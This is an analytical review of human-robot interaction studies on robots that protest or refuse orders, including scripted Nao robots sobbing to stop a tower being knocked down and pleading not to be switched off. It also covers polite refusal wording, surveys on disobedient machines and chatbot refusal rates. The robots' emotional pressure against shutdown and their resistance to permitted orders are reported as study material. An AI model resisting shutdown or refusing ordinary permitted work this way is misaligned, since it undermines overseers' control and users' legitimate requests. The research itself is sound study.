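Briggs and Scheutz, in *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, had students at Tufts University give spoken orders to a Nao, the robot from their table-edge demonstration, to make it knock down three towers of aluminium cans, one blue, one yellow and one red. One tower was enough, but students were encouraged to knock down as many cans as possible. Just before the task, the robot put the last can on the red tower, raised its arms in triumph and said that it had built the tower itself and was very proud of it.

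For ten of the students, the robot then obeyed every order. For the rest, it resisted orders to knock down the red tower, and its response changed each time they repeated the order:

1. It pointed out that it had just built the tower.
2. It said that it had worked really hard on it.
3. It said "Please, no!", knelt with its head in its hand and made sobbing noises.
4. It walked slowly towards the tower with its head down.

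So the robot protests but doesn't refuse in the end. A student who wanted the tower down only had to keep giving the order.

In another version, the protesting robot had only watched a second Nao build the tower, and it protested on the builder's behalf. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues repeated this version, but the protesting robot was either a Nao or a modified iRobot Create, which is not humanoid.

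| Robot that receives the orders | Students | Left the red tower standing |
|---|---|---|
| Nao that doesn't protest | 10 | 0 |
| Nao that built the tower, first experiment | 10 | 4 |
| Nao that built the tower, second experiment | 13 | 8 |
| Nao that watched another build it | 14 | 7 |
| Nao that watched, appearance study | 13 | 4 |
| Non-humanoid robot that watched, appearance study | 14 | 3 |

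Altogether, 26 of the 64 students given a protesting robot (about 40%) left the tower standing. One of the 26 never gave the order, so the robot never protested, according to a footnote in Briggs and Scheutz's first report on this work, *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress*. Only ten students had a robot that didn't protest, and the comparison with them is barely statistically significant (p = .043, one-sided). But all ten knocked the tower down, so the protest probably did make a difference.

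The protest also delayed people who eventually got the robot to obey. In the first experiment, eight of the ten students sent the robot to another tower after it objected, and the other two had already left the red tower for last. Some tried to bargain, although their instructions listed the only four commands the robot could understand. One told the robot to knock down the tower and then rebuild it, and another offered to help rebuild it.

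Students gave way about as often when the robot protested on another robot's behalf. Briggs and Scheutz conclude that the protest matters more than the identity of the robot whose work is at stake. Briggs and colleagues conclude that behaviour matters more than a humanlike appearance. Both conclusions are plausible, but these groups are too small to rule out a moderate difference. The Nao that had watched the construction persuaded 7 of 14 students in one study and 4 of 13 in the other, with nearly the same script, so differences of this size can easily arise by chance.

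### Whether the robot had to obey

Students in the first experiment rated the protesting robot less cooperative than the one that obeyed (6.1 against 8.7 on a scale from 1 to 9), but much better at comprehending (7.9 against 4.1). This resembles the warehouse result, where the refusing robot's largest gain in trust was in competence. A robot that objects to a specific order seems to have understood it.

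Briggs and colleagues also asked their 27 participants how far the robot was supposed to obey, and how they interpreted "supposed to". About 13 said people had designed or programmed it to obey. Six said it could have done otherwise but should have followed orders in this task, and three mentioned only the task. The remaining five said robots in general ought to obey humans, or that people should design them to.

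These answers are some of the most direct evidence on what people mean when they say that a machine should obey. Only five of the 27 stated a general rule that robots should obey. The most common answer was about the robot's purpose, which fits the argument that people see machines as tools. Briggs and colleagues point out that people may not think of one another this way. A student might well say that a human assistant was supposed to follow orders in the experiment, but presumably not because the assistant was built to.

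Participants thought the humanoid robot had a stronger obligation to obey than the robot that looked least like a person, averaging 7.0 against 5.2 on a scale from 1 (no obligation) to 9 (obey without question). This is the opposite of what we would expect if the tool view led people to demand more obedience. The article prints two test statistics for this difference that don't match, though either would make it significant. Briggs and colleagues suggest that people may see a humanlike robot as more capable of having obligations. If so, making a robot more humanlike could make its disobedience look more like insubordination and less like a fault.

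Participants who left the red tower standing were also less inclined to say that the robot was supposed to knock it down (3.9 against 7.7 for those who insisted). They may have given in because they thought the robot had no such duty, but since they answered after the task, they may just as easily have been justifying what they had already done.

### Asking to stay switched on

A robot can also object to what a person is about to do to it. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, mostly students, plan a week and play a question game with a Nao robot for about ten minutes. A voice over the loudspeakers then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. With 43 of them, the robot cried out that it didn't want this and was scared it wouldn't "brighten up again".

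Of the 43 people whose robot objected to being switched off, 13 left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot did not object. Those who switched off an objecting robot waited 10.0 seconds on average before trying to, compared with 4.7 seconds for those who heard no objection. Most of the extra delay came from people whose robot had been businesslike during the games.

| Robot's manner during the games | Seconds before switching off, no objection | Seconds before switching off, objection |
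|---|---|---|
| Chatty, with jokes and personal stories | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| Businesslike | 4.3 | 14.4 |

Horstmann and colleagues had expected the chatty robot's objection to cause the longest delay. They suggest that the plea puzzled people more when it came from a robot that had shown no feelings before. The times in that group varied widely (standard deviation 15.4 seconds), so a few very long hesitations may account for much of the average.

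Switching the robot off was optional in that experiment, so nobody had to choose between the robot's request and an instruction. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) told 106 students in Hungary beforehand to turn the Nao off after a board task. When the students reached for the button, the robot said it was afraid of the dark and asked them not to turn it off.

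Őrsi and colleagues report that 35 of the students, or 33%, complied with the robot's request. The 35 include students who only told the experimenter that they didn't know what to do, which is a weaker response than siding with the robot. The similarity to Horstmann and colleagues' 30% is therefore weak evidence that a human instruction makes little difference. Every student heard the plea, so the experiment can't show how many would have hesitated without it.

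Őrsi and colleagues also varied the students' position. In the board task, some directed the robot, some traded directions with it as equals, and some only talked to it. The shares who left it on were 28%, 34% and 36%, differences that could easily be due to chance. Students who had directed the robot did switch it off more quickly, and those among them who left it on took longer to decide. So being in charge may make it easier to dismiss a robot's wishes, but the evidence is thin because only ten students in that group left it on.

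### Sympathy, surprise and trust

People might give way to a robot because they trust its judgment, feel sorry for it, or are caught off guard. None of these experiments reports a separate measure of trust in the robot, so the evidence on people's motives is indirect.

Sympathy is the reason people give most often. Of the 14 people who left Horstmann and colleagues' robot on (including the one whose robot hadn't objected), eight said they felt sorry for it, six said they didn't want to act against its will, and only one mentioned surprise. Of the six students in the appearance study who explained why they had spared the tower, five mentioned guilt or the robot's distress, and the sixth doubted that the robot would ever knock it down.

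But sympathy doesn't fully explain who gives way to the robot's protest. Ordering the robot to destroy its tower made most students uncomfortable, and one wrote afterwards of being "marginally more susceptible to robotic emotional manipulation" than expected. Yet Briggs and Scheutz found no reliable difference in discomfort between the students who went through with it and those who didn't.

People's beliefs about who controls the robot may also matter. In the second tower experiment, students who insisted were more likely to think that someone was controlling the robot remotely (7.6 against 4.4 out of 9), as the experimenter was. The robot's sobbing is presumably less moving to people who think a person is producing it. This pattern didn't recur when the robot protested on another's behalf.

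Surprise explains why people hesitate better than it explains why they give in to the robot. It fits the long delays with the businesslike robot, and about half of the Hungarian students mentioned surprise in their interviews. Őrsi and colleagues also found that students who reported more tension were more likely to leave the robot on. But their tension score includes statements such as "I was very unsure whether I should turn NAO off", and they counted undecided students as complying with the robot, so the score and the outcome both partly measure indecision.

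There is little evidence that people gave in to the robots' protests because they trusted the robots. A robot that says it is afraid of the dark gives people no reason to think the instruction was a mistake, unlike the warehouse robot, which pointed out an emergency exit. Students who felt more at ease with the Hungarian robot were more likely to switch it off, whereas they should have been less likely to if trust were the reason for giving in. Őrsi and colleagues chose the statistical model behind this result after trying several, so the result needs confirmation.

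Participants also lost little by giving way. The tower task required only one tower to fall, and leaving a robot switched on for a few minutes is no inconvenience. People might be much less willing to give way if it meant missing a deadline.

A robot that persuades people by crying may make it harder for them to calibrate their trust, because the crying can affect them whether or not the robot is right. Briggs and Scheutz hope that a robot could use protest to talk someone out of an unethical order, but they warn that the same displays could distress people or lead them into harm. Őrsi and colleagues imagine people in a burning building following a robot away from the emergency exit.

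None of these studies put a human in the robot's place. A human assistant who sobbed over a tower of cans would probably persuade more than 40% of students, but that is a guess. Horstmann and colleagues describe a repeat of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments with a robot as the victim. All the participants followed the experimenter's instructions up to the highest electric shock, compared with 40% in Milgram's corresponding experiment with a human victim. The comparison is rough, because the experiments took place decades apart and neither victim was disobeying anyone, but it suggests that people disregard a machine's protests more readily than a human's, perhaps because they doubt that a machine can suffer.

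### Matching the rebuke to the request

The tower robot appeals to people's feelings, whereas a robot that refuses on moral grounds implies that the person giving the order has done something wrong. In politeness theory, this is a threat to the person's "face", the public self-image that people want others to respect. The speaker's choice of words can make the threat stronger or weaker.

Jackson, Wen and Williams, in *Tact in Noncompliance*, tested whether a robot should word its refusal more strongly when the request is worse. The 58 American participants watched videos of a Pepper robot teaching two students to play the board game Battleship. When one student leaves the room, the other asks the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check whether there is money in the absent student's wallet. The robot answers with a question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look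 in her wallet?") or a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"). Every participant saw all four combinations of request and reply and rated each reply on a scale from not harsh enough to too harsh.

| Request | Robot replies with a question | Robot replies with a rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| Give a hint | About right | Much too harsh |
| Look in the wallet | Perhaps not harsh enough | About right |

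The evidence is very strong for the rebuke to the hint request and weak for the other three combinations of request and reply. That rebuke was also the only reply that clearly made participants like the robot less than they had at the start. An overly gentle reply to the wallet request had no such effect, so Jackson and colleagues advise designers to err on the gentle side.

Participants thought giving the hint was much more acceptable than looking in the wallet, though not entirely acceptable. A robot that scolds someone for asking for a hint therefore comes close to a needless refusal. People liked it less, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of declining from the effect of the lecture, because it included no robot that gave the hint and none that declined without comment. The question also isn't an open refusal, since the student could answer "yes, I'm sure" and wait to see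 what happens.

Jackson and colleagues assume that people judge a rude robot about as harshly as a rude human. They didn't test this, because no one in their videos makes the same request of a human teacher.

### The gender of the robot and the requester

Pepper has a rather feminine voice and shape, so people may have objected to its rebuke partly because they expect women to be more deferential. Jackson, Williams and Smith (2020) therefore reran the Battleship scenario with a robot called either Alice or Bob, and with either a man or a woman making the request (*Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance*).

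Jackson, Williams and Smith's results suggest that people take a refusal better from a male robot than from a female one, as they had predicted from research on how people judge assertive women. They had also predicted that refusing a man would be received worse than refusing a woman, because masculinity is linked to entitlement, but the results pointed the other way. People also seemed to favour robots of the same gender as the people interacting with them or watching. The researchers describe the interplay of these effects as complicated and say only that each "may" exist.

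If the effect of the robot's gender is real, it supports the idea that people judge machines by the norms they apply to one another. Someone who saw a robot purely as a tool would have no reason to accept a refusal more readily from Bob than from Alice. But the experiment doesn't show whether people penalize Alice more for refusing than they would a human woman.

### Plain and polite refusals

People often soften a refusal by being indirect. They hint, joke or talk in generalities, and the listener works out that the answer is no. Mott, Smith and colleagues, in *We Don’t Ask Such Things*, tested whether this also works for robots. They took an earlier laboratory experiment, which had used 31 engineering students, and repeated it online with 200 people.

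In the story, Sam and Riley are building circuits with a robot that keeps their scores and gives them codes to collect their pay. While Sam is out of the room, Riley asks the robot to tamper with the paycodes, help with cheating, join in bullying or play a prank. The robot replies in one of four styles taken from politeness research. Each participant watched four short videos and rated the replies from 1 to 7. A higher score in the harshness column means a harsher reply.

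| Style of reply | Harshness | Effectiveness | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt: says directly that the request is wrong | 3.83 | 5.17 | 5.76 |
| Formal: direct, but apologises and defers to rules | 2.25 | 5.13 | 6.14 |
| Friendly: informal and indirect, appeals to belonging to the group | 3.18 | 4.63 | 5.24 |
| Hinting: very indirect, with generalities and understatement | 3.13 | 4.05 | 5.14 |

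Participants rated both direct styles more effective and more appropriate than the two indirect ones. They rated the formal style the most appropriate and the most polite. A robot can apparently refuse directly without being harsh, which helps to reconcile this result with Jackson and colleagues' advice to be gentle. Their study couldn't separate the effects of directness and harshness, because its rebuke was both direct and harsh and its question was both indirect and mild.

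The warehouse robot's refusal is close to the formal style, since it begins with "Sorry" and cites safety regulations. Some of the trust it earned may be due to this polite wording. A robot that refused the same order with a hint or a rebuke might have earned less trust, even if it kept the exit just as clear.

Mott and colleagues also expected people to find a reply more proportionate when its force matched the seriousness of the request. They looked for an interaction between force and seriousness, found strong evidence against one, and concluded that their data don't support the idea. But the rating scale runs from too polite (1) to too harsh (7), with the right level at 4, so matched replies can be rated more proportionate without an interaction. A serious request makes every reply look milder, and blunt wording makes a reply look harsher whatever the request. If these effects add up,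 the averages imply a score of about 3.2 for a blunt reply to the paycode request, still too polite, and about 4.3 for a blunt reply to the prank, slightly too harsh. Jackson and colleagues' results have the same additive form, so the two experiments agree better than they seem to.

On average, participants thought every style was more polite than Riley deserved, but they still found the most polite style, the formal one, the most appropriate. This is consistent with people wanting a machine to stay deferential even while it refuses them. However, people might also prefer a human colleague to stay courteous with someone like Riley, and the experiment did not include a human colleague for comparison.

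### Manners for robots and for people

Mott and colleagues report that people found indirect wording uncanny, irritating or at odds with the norms of working together. If people accept the same wording from humans, they expect different manners from a robot. There is less evidence for these reactions than for the preference for direct wording. The comments come from an open question about what else participants would want to know, and only five of the 200 mentioned the robot's choice of language. One complained that the robot didn't say yes or no but "was just like 'dang wow u really asked that huh.'"

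Mott and colleagues also asked all participants how natural the replies were. The four styles scored between 4.58 and 4.91, with moderate evidence that style made no difference. People evidently thought hints worked badly, but most didn't find them especially unnatural for a robot.

A hint might work badly from a human too. Riley has asked for something plainly wrong, and a colleague who replied with vague generalities could seem evasive or passive-aggressive. Participants found the hinting style harsher than politeness research predicts for humans, and Mott and colleagues suspect that this robot couldn't deliver a hint convincingly. If so, the problem may be its voice or expression. To find out, a researcher would have to film a human colleague giving the same four replies and see whether hinting counts against the robot more than the human.

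Many participants raised questions that had little to do with wording. About 65 asked how the robot took the context into account, including whether Riley had done this before. Some asked whether the robot had authority over the two workers, like a manager. About 20 were concerned about the data it collected or passed on, for example whether it would report Riley to someone else or tell Sam. A human colleague could also report Riley, but a robot that keeps the scores and hands out the pay could routinely record every request. Some people may therefore be uneasy about a robot that refuses because they worry about who else will learn of the request.

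## Unease about machines that can disobey: surveys and attitude experiments

In the laboratory studies, people reacted to a robot that objected to a specific order. Some people might be uneasy earlier, as soon as they know that a machine can disobey. Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* begins with a famous image of this fear, the computer HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which takes over a spacecraft and kills most of the crew. When a returning astronaut orders HAL to open the door, it calmly replies that it can't.

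HAL and the warehouse robot refuse in similar words, so something other than the wording must make HAL frightening. A viewer could object that HAL acts on its own plans, that nobody can overrule it, or that this refusal will leave a man to die. Someone who dislikes machines acting on their own initiative should also dislike an obedient robot that starts tidying the kitchen unasked. Someone who fears losing control might accept any refusal that a person can override. Someone who objects only to what HAL refused has no reason to object to the warehouse robot. A survey question about "disobedient machines" doesn't distinguish between these people.

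### Robots that can disregard commands

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, tested whether the ability to disobey is enough to make people uneasy. Participants in the United States watched a video of robots performing various tasks. For some, the researchers presented the robots as autonomous and able to disregard human commands. For others, they presented them as able only to follow commands. They then measured four things:

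- realistic threat, meaning danger to people's jobs, resources and safety
- identity threat, meaning danger to human identity and distinctiveness
- attitudes towards robots
- support for robotics research.

People who had seen the supposedly autonomous robots found robots in general more threatening in both ways, had more negative attitudes towards them and were more opposed to research on them.

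This is better evidence of discomfort with disobedient machines than anything in the warehouse experiment, where people trusted the refusing robot more. The two results are compatible, because Złotowski and colleagues asked about robots in general, while Briggs and Wasylyshyn asked about one robot with a good reason. Just as many people distrust politicians but like their own representative, someone could be alarmed by the idea of robots that ignore people and still approve of the one that kept the emergency exit clear.

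Both kinds of threat statistically accounted for part of the rise in negative attitudes and in opposition to research, and realistic threats were often more important. People seem to have worried more about their jobs and safety than about what makes humans special. But the direction of cause and effect is uncertain, since people who have just come to dislike robots may report more of every kind of threat. The results are also averages, which could reflect mild concern among most viewers or strong alarm among a few.

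A bigger problem is that the robots differed in two ways. The ones that could disregard commands were also autonomous, and autonomous robots may worry people even if they always obey. For example, a robot that works without instructions threatens someone's job more obviously than one that needs a person to direct it, whether or not it can refuse orders.

### Initiative without disobedience

Stapels and Eyssel (2021), in *Robocalypse?*, varied a robot's autonomy without mentioning disobedience. They analysed answers from 163 students at a German university who read about VIVA, a social home robot about as tall as a primary school child. In one version, VIVA moves around and goes to its charging station on command. In the other, it decides when to do these things. Students also read a scene in which they come home and want to relax. The less autonomous VIVA waits for them to ask for music,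 while the more autonomous one notices their nod and offers to play some.

| Measure (1–7) | Less autonomous | More autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Trust that it is reliable and competent | 3.52 | 3.56 |
| Trust that it is benevolent | 2.65 | 2.89 |
| Likeability | 4.76 | 5.18 |
| Mixed feelings | 3.96 | 4.27 |

Students liked the more autonomous robot better than the less autonomous one and trusted the two about equally. They also had more mixed feelings about the more autonomous robot, but this difference was no longer significant once Stapels and Eyssel controlled for how readily each student uses new technology.

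The experiment helps to interpret the one with the videos, though it isn't a replication. The table below sorts the robots by whether they act on their own initiative and whether they can disregard an order.

| | Doesn't disregard orders | Can disregard orders |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for orders | Złotowski and colleagues' non-autonomous robots; the less autonomous VIVA | The refusing warehouse robot |
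| Acts on its own initiative | The more autonomous VIVA | Złotowski and colleagues' autonomous robots |

Złotowski and colleagues compared robots that had no initiative and had to obey with robots that had initiative and could disregard orders. Stapels and Eyssel varied only initiative, among robots that could not disregard orders, and found little sign that it reduces trust. Together, the results suggest that the ability to disregard orders disturbed Złotowski's American viewers. A direct test would use the same robots, all with initiative, vary only whether they could disregard orders, and ask the same questions about them.

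This reading is weaker than it looks, because the students barely noticed the difference in VIVA's autonomy. People in a pilot study rated the more autonomous robot in the scene 1.95 points higher for autonomy on a 7-point scale, but in the main experiment the gap was only 0.37 points. If the students thought the two robots were almost equally autonomous, the similar levels of trust they reported are weak evidence about how autonomy affects trust.

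VIVA also asks before it plays anything, so the user has the final say. A robot's initiative probably bothers people more when they feel they have little control over the outcome. If so, a robot that chose the music and ignored objections would have done worse, even if nobody had given it an order it could refuse.

Students also listed positive and negative thoughts about having VIVA at home. Of the 576 negative thoughts, 143 were about privacy and data security, and 81 were about losing autonomy, for example by depending on the robot. Only 22 were about realistic threats, such as the "danger of becoming autonomous". So these students were more likely to worry about giving up control by relying on an obliging robot than about a robot taking it from them. However, the description gave them no reason to think about disobedience, and people who had just read about robots that ignore commands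 would presumably have mentioned it more.

### Giving way at the lift

People can also want robots to defer to them when nobody has given an order. In *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024) say that most people expect service robots to be submissive. They cite several earlier studies in which people gave robots a low social role, such as assistant, machine or servant. In one of these, Dautenhahn and others (2005) asked whether a robot companion should be a friend, an assistant or a butler.

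Their own 335 participants were English speakers with an average age of 42, and 93% had no experience with robots. Asked what role they gave a humanoid delivery robot, 41% chose machine, 30% assistant, 16% tool and 12% servant. Only two people chose colleague and three chose friend. These answers bear on whether people see a robot that refuses as faulty or as insubordinate. "Machine" and "tool" together account for 57%, so only a minority seem to see robots as servants, though "assistant" could fit either view.

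In the experiment, participants imagined being in a hurry, with heavy shopping, in front of a small lift in a high-rise building. A robot arrived with a food delivery, and the lift had room for only one of them. Beforehand, about two thirds of the participants read that the robot would "give priority to humans" and that its behaviour was submissive. The rest read that it would "not always give priority to humans" and that its behaviour was dominant. The robot either asked "Would you please let me go first?" or commanded "Let me go first!", and explained that the food would get cold. Participants then chose who should go first, knowing that they would wait 30 seconds if they chose the robot.

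| What participants had read | Let a polite robot go first | Let a commanding robot go first |
|---|---|---|
| It gives way to people | 62% and 68% | 50% and 56% |
| It doesn't always give way | 83% | 65% |

The top row has two figures in each cell because Babel and colleagues split those participants into two groups. The robot eventually waited in one group and went first anyway in the other.

Participants who had read that the robot doesn't always give way put the chance that it would go first at 75% on average, compared with 30% for the others. They were also more willing to let it go first. So people may want robots to defer partly because they are used to the idea, and may want less deference if they come to expect something else. The experiment can't show how many people expect robots to give way in ordinary life, because the researchers told participants what to expect.

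Participants still accepted the robot less when it gave a command or went first, and politeness didn't make up for its going first when they had expected it to wait. But reactions depended heavily on whether the robot had stopped them from doing what they wanted. In the group where the polite robot unexpectedly went first, those who had meant to take the lift themselves reported more than twice as much reactance (anger or resistance at having one's freedom threatened) as those who had meant to let the robot go first (5.60 against 2.43), although the robot behaved identically towards both. People who like robots may have been more willing to give way, so frustration may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a blanket objection to assertive machines seems unlikely to produce such different reactions.

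### A human courier

Babel and colleagues also asked participants whether they would let a human courier go first if the courier behaved the same way. In three of the six groups, significantly more people said they would give way to the human.

| What the robot did | Let the robot go first | Would let a human go first |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded, then waited | 50% | 72% |
| Commanded, then went first | 56% | 76% |
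| Asked politely, then waited | 68% | 86% |

All three groups had read that the robot gives way to people. Babel and colleagues report no significant difference in the other groups, including both that had read that the robot doesn't always give way. The usual gap of about 20 points might therefore depend on people thinking of the robot as submissive. Someone who thinks it is entitled to the lift may treat it much like a human courier.

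That result would be important if it held up, but the comparison is weak. Participants saw a video of the robot and only imagined the human. They always answered about the human second, and giving way to an imaginary courier didn't make them wait 30 seconds. Babel and colleagues list the imagined comparison among their study's limitations and left a planned hypothesis for a follow-up because of problems with it.

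The lift scenario is also more about priority than obedience. Neither the robot nor the courier works for the person waiting, and nobody gives either of them an instruction. People could think their own shopping matters more than a robot's delivery without having a view on whether the robot should refuse its employer's orders.

### Whose robot it is

In 2015 the Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank on the ethics of robotics, published a poll that does ask about orders. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports the results, from 325 responses. There were two cases:

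- Emma, 68, is an alcoholic in poor health who can't fetch things for herself. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking. She commands her care robot to bring her an alcoholic drink.
- Jack, 42, is severely obese and has lost the use of his right side after a stroke. His doctor has advised a healthy diet. He commands his care robot to bring him junk food.

Poll respondents answered two questions, "should the care robot fetch the drink for her?" and "should the robot bring him the food?" They could choose never, sometimes, often or always, and they answered for both a robot the patient owned and one somebody else owned.

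More than three quarters said that a robot should obey at least sometimes if the patient owned it, but fewer than half said so if somebody else owned it. Those who answered "never" for the patient's own robot gave the same answer for somebody else's, and almost half of those who had answered "always" switched to "never". The people who switched apparently believe that a machine must obey its owner rather than whoever is speaking to it.

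The nurse experiments had a similar problem, since a robot that refused the doctor was doing what the patient wanted. If a hospital owns Emma's robot and wants her to stop drinking, the robot that refuses her is obeying the hospital. The poll therefore measures who respondents think should be in charge at least as much as whether they think a machine may refuse.

When asked directly whether the robot's decision should depend on who owns it, respondents split about evenly. Robohub contrasts this split with the large effect of ownership on the earlier answers. But the two results may be consistent, because the half who thought ownership should matter could have produced the whole effect.

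In the comments, respondents raised separate objections that the answer options combine. One wrote that "people should be able to do whatever they want with their property", a claim about owners that would apply equally to a car. Another came close to strict obedience, writing, "I disagree with giving the robot any choice in the action." A third accepted a machine that objects, provided that the patient has the final say, and proposed that the robot refuse once or twice and then obey, much as the robot with the can tower protested and finally gave in.

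Many respondents wanted the robot to obey a patient even against medical advice, whereas people approved of robots that refused to block an exit. The difference is probably about who would be harmed. The patient is mainly risking her own health, but a blocked exit endangers people who had no part in the order. Many people think adults may take risks with their own lives, so they could want obedience in the first case and refusal in the second without having a special rule for machines.

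### What a volunteer poll can show

The people who answered this poll chose to take part, so we can't use the results to estimate what the public thinks. A random sample of 325 people would usually give a result within about 5 or 6 percentage points of the true figure, but that margin doesn't apply when people select themselves.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of the public think a care robot should always obey, but these people are half as likely as everyone else to answer a poll about robot ethics. Only about 18% of the responses would then favour constant obedience. Collecting a hundred thousand responses would not bring the figure closer to 30%, because these people would still be less likely to answer.

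The effect of ownership is more trustworthy than the answers about either owner alone, because the same respondents answered about both. A respondent's general preference for obedient robots would influence both answers, so it cancels out when the two are compared. But asking about the two owners together may have exaggerated the effect. A person who answers one question and then reads "What if Emma owns the care robot?" can easily infer that the owner is supposed to matter.

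### Who is most uneasy

There is little evidence about which people object most to disobedient machines, because most research on individual differences concerns attitudes to robots in general. In that research, women are often more negative than men, and people with no experience of robots are often more negative than those with some, while results for age conflict. These differences may not carry over to refusals, since a person could dislike robots and still prefer one that refuses a dangerous order to one that carries it out.

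In the VIVA experiment, students who were readier to use new technology had slightly fewer mixed feelings about the robot (r = −0.17). Only 43 of the 163 students were interested in living with VIVA, and each extra point of mixed feelings was associated with 45% higher odds of saying no. The experiment involved no disobedience, however. Players in the firefighting game did encounter disobedience, but there was only weak evidence that warier players trusted the robot less afterwards.

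People might become more uneasy about robots in old age because they are more likely to depend on them. The elderly Finns who heard about the nursing robot feared being unable to talk it out of following a doctor's order. Even an obedient robot can leave the person it cares for with no control if it takes orders from someone else.

Unease about robots isn't limited to Western countries either. Ferrari et al. describe research in which 900 Japanese respondents commented on videos of humanlike robots in everyday situations. Many feared that the robots would threaten human relations and human identity, much like the identity threat that Złotowski and colleagues measured in the United States. The researchers used different videos and questions, so we can't conclude that the two countries are equally uneasy.

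Many of the Japanese respondents also feared that people would use such robots for evil. People with that fear have less reason to want strict obedience, since a robot that follows every order is more useful to a criminal than one that refuses some. Scientific American likewise tells readers to worry about "devious human masters" and misunderstood commands instead of disobedient machines. So a general measure of how threatening people find robots could group together people who want more obedience and people who want less.

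Experience may also be changing attitudes. The poll dates from 2015 and the experiment with the videos from 2017, before many people used chatbots that sometimes decline requests. People who have experienced such refusals might now find them unremarkable, or might have become less patient with them.

### Asking the same question about people

Unease about machines that can disobey doesn't by itself show that people expect more obedience from machines, because they may be just as uneasy about humans who can disobey. Neither Złotowski and colleagues nor the Open Roboethics Initiative compared the two. In its poll, the Initiative likened the robot's tasks to a home nurse's, but it didn't ask whether a human nurse should bring Emma a drink.

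A pollster could easily add a human comparison by asking a random half of the respondents about a robot and the other half about a human carer, with the same patient, doctor and order. Nobody owns a carer, so the nearest equivalent would be whether the patient or the hospital employs the carer. If respondents also thought that a carer employed by the patient should fetch the drink more readily than one employed by the hospital, the effect of ownership would reflect ordinary ideas about who is in charge. If the effect appeared only for the robot, it would suggest that people treat the machine as property.

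The experiment with the videos is harder to adapt because people already assume that human workers can disregard commands, so telling them this wouldn't have much effect. Researchers could instead ask people how free employees and robots should each be to refuse an instruction they consider wrong. A large gap in employees' favor would show that people allow machines less freedom to refuse, but not whether they would also judge a machine more harshly for refusing.

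## Refusals by chatbots and AI agents in use

Far more people have had a chatbot refuse a request than have given orders to a robot. These refusals differ from the warehouse robot's in that the user gave the order personally and wanted the result, there is usually no concrete reason for refusing, such as an emergency exit, and the request may be entirely harmless.

### Correct answers, invented answers and refusals

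Chatbots sometimes invent an answer and present it as fact. They can avoid some of these mistakes by declining questions they can't answer reliably. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how users react to such refusals. They recruited 599 American adults online and showed each 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. After each question, a response appeared as if a chatbot were typing it. Some responses were correct, some were refusals, and some were false answers that the researchers had asked GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro to write.

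| Chatbot | Correct answers | Invented answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never refuses | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Refuses rarely | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Refuses often | 7 | 7 | 4 |

One version of each refusing chatbot said only that it couldn't answer. The other added a reason, either that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5. Whichever refusing chatbot they used, they were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with invented ones and least satisfied with refusals. They also rated the invented answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones on a 5-point scale, so they had some sense that the invented answers were flawed.

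Participants apparently preferred a doubtful answer to none, which is fairly reasonable when nothing depends on the answer. They rated the accuracy of all answers at 3.5 on average, which puts the invented ones at about 3.1, still slightly above the midpoint of the scale. The result therefore doesn't show that people prefer an answer they know to be false.

Giving a reason made refusals more acceptable, but only when they were rare:

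| Satisfaction with refusals (1–5) | No reason | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2 refusals in 18 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 refusals in 18 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The gain in the bottom row is small enough to be due to chance. Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations can't make up for refusing too often. Participants may instead have tired of the explanations themselves. The chatbot had only two reasons, so participants who met four refusals read each one twice, and a reason that seemed considered at first may sound like a stock phrase when repeated. An experiment with four different reasons would help to separate these two possibilities.

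All these refusals were of the "I can't" kind. Briggs and colleagues argued that nobody should mind a robot that declines because it lacks the knowledge, but participants clearly minded not getting an answer, though that doesn't show whether they blamed the chatbot.

### Opinions of the chatbot as a whole

After the last question, participants rated the chatbot on 13 items, including whether it was competent, trustworthy, reliable and useful, and whether they intended to use it. The average scores didn't differ reliably (p = .70) between groups whose chatbot had never refused, refused twice or refused four times, with or without giving reasons. Nahar and colleagues mention earlier research with a similar result, in which systems that withheld uncertain predictions seemed as competent and trustworthy as systems that always made a prediction.

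So people can dislike a refusal without thinking less of the agent. The evidence about trust is weaker, because Nahar and colleagues averaged all 13 items into one score. If refusing made the chatbot seem slightly less useful but more trustworthy, the two effects could cancel out in the average.

The satisfaction ratings also suggest that the refusals didn't lower satisfaction with the chatbot's other answers. Over all 18 responses, satisfaction averaged 3.38 for the chatbot that never refused and 3.21 for the one that refused twice and gave reasons (p = .049). Sixteen answers at 3.38 and two refusals at 1.91 would average 3.22, so the refusals alone account for the difference.

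Nahar and colleagues found that participants rated the chatbot's answers equally accurate, and the chatbot equally confident in them, whether or not it sometimes refused. The researchers had wondered whether refusals might make the remaining answers more believable, as an adviser who sometimes says "I don't know" can seem more careful. They take the result to mean that users don't automatically see caution as a sign of good judgment.

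However, half of the refusing chatbots' answers in this experiment were false, the same share as for the chatbot that never refused. The researchers also rotated the refusals across the questions instead of placing them on the hard ones. Participants who trusted the refusing chatbots no more than the other one were therefore judging them correctly. To test whether people recognise real caution, researchers would need a chatbot that mostly refuses the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

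### People who want a definite answer

Participants with a high need for cognitive closure, meaning a desire for definite answers and a dislike of uncertainty, did think less of the refusing chatbots, although the averages don't show this. Those who scored one standard deviation above the mean on a questionnaire measuring this need rated the chatbot that never refused 0.41 points higher overall than the ones that did (p = .003). There was no reliable difference at the mean or one standard deviation below it.

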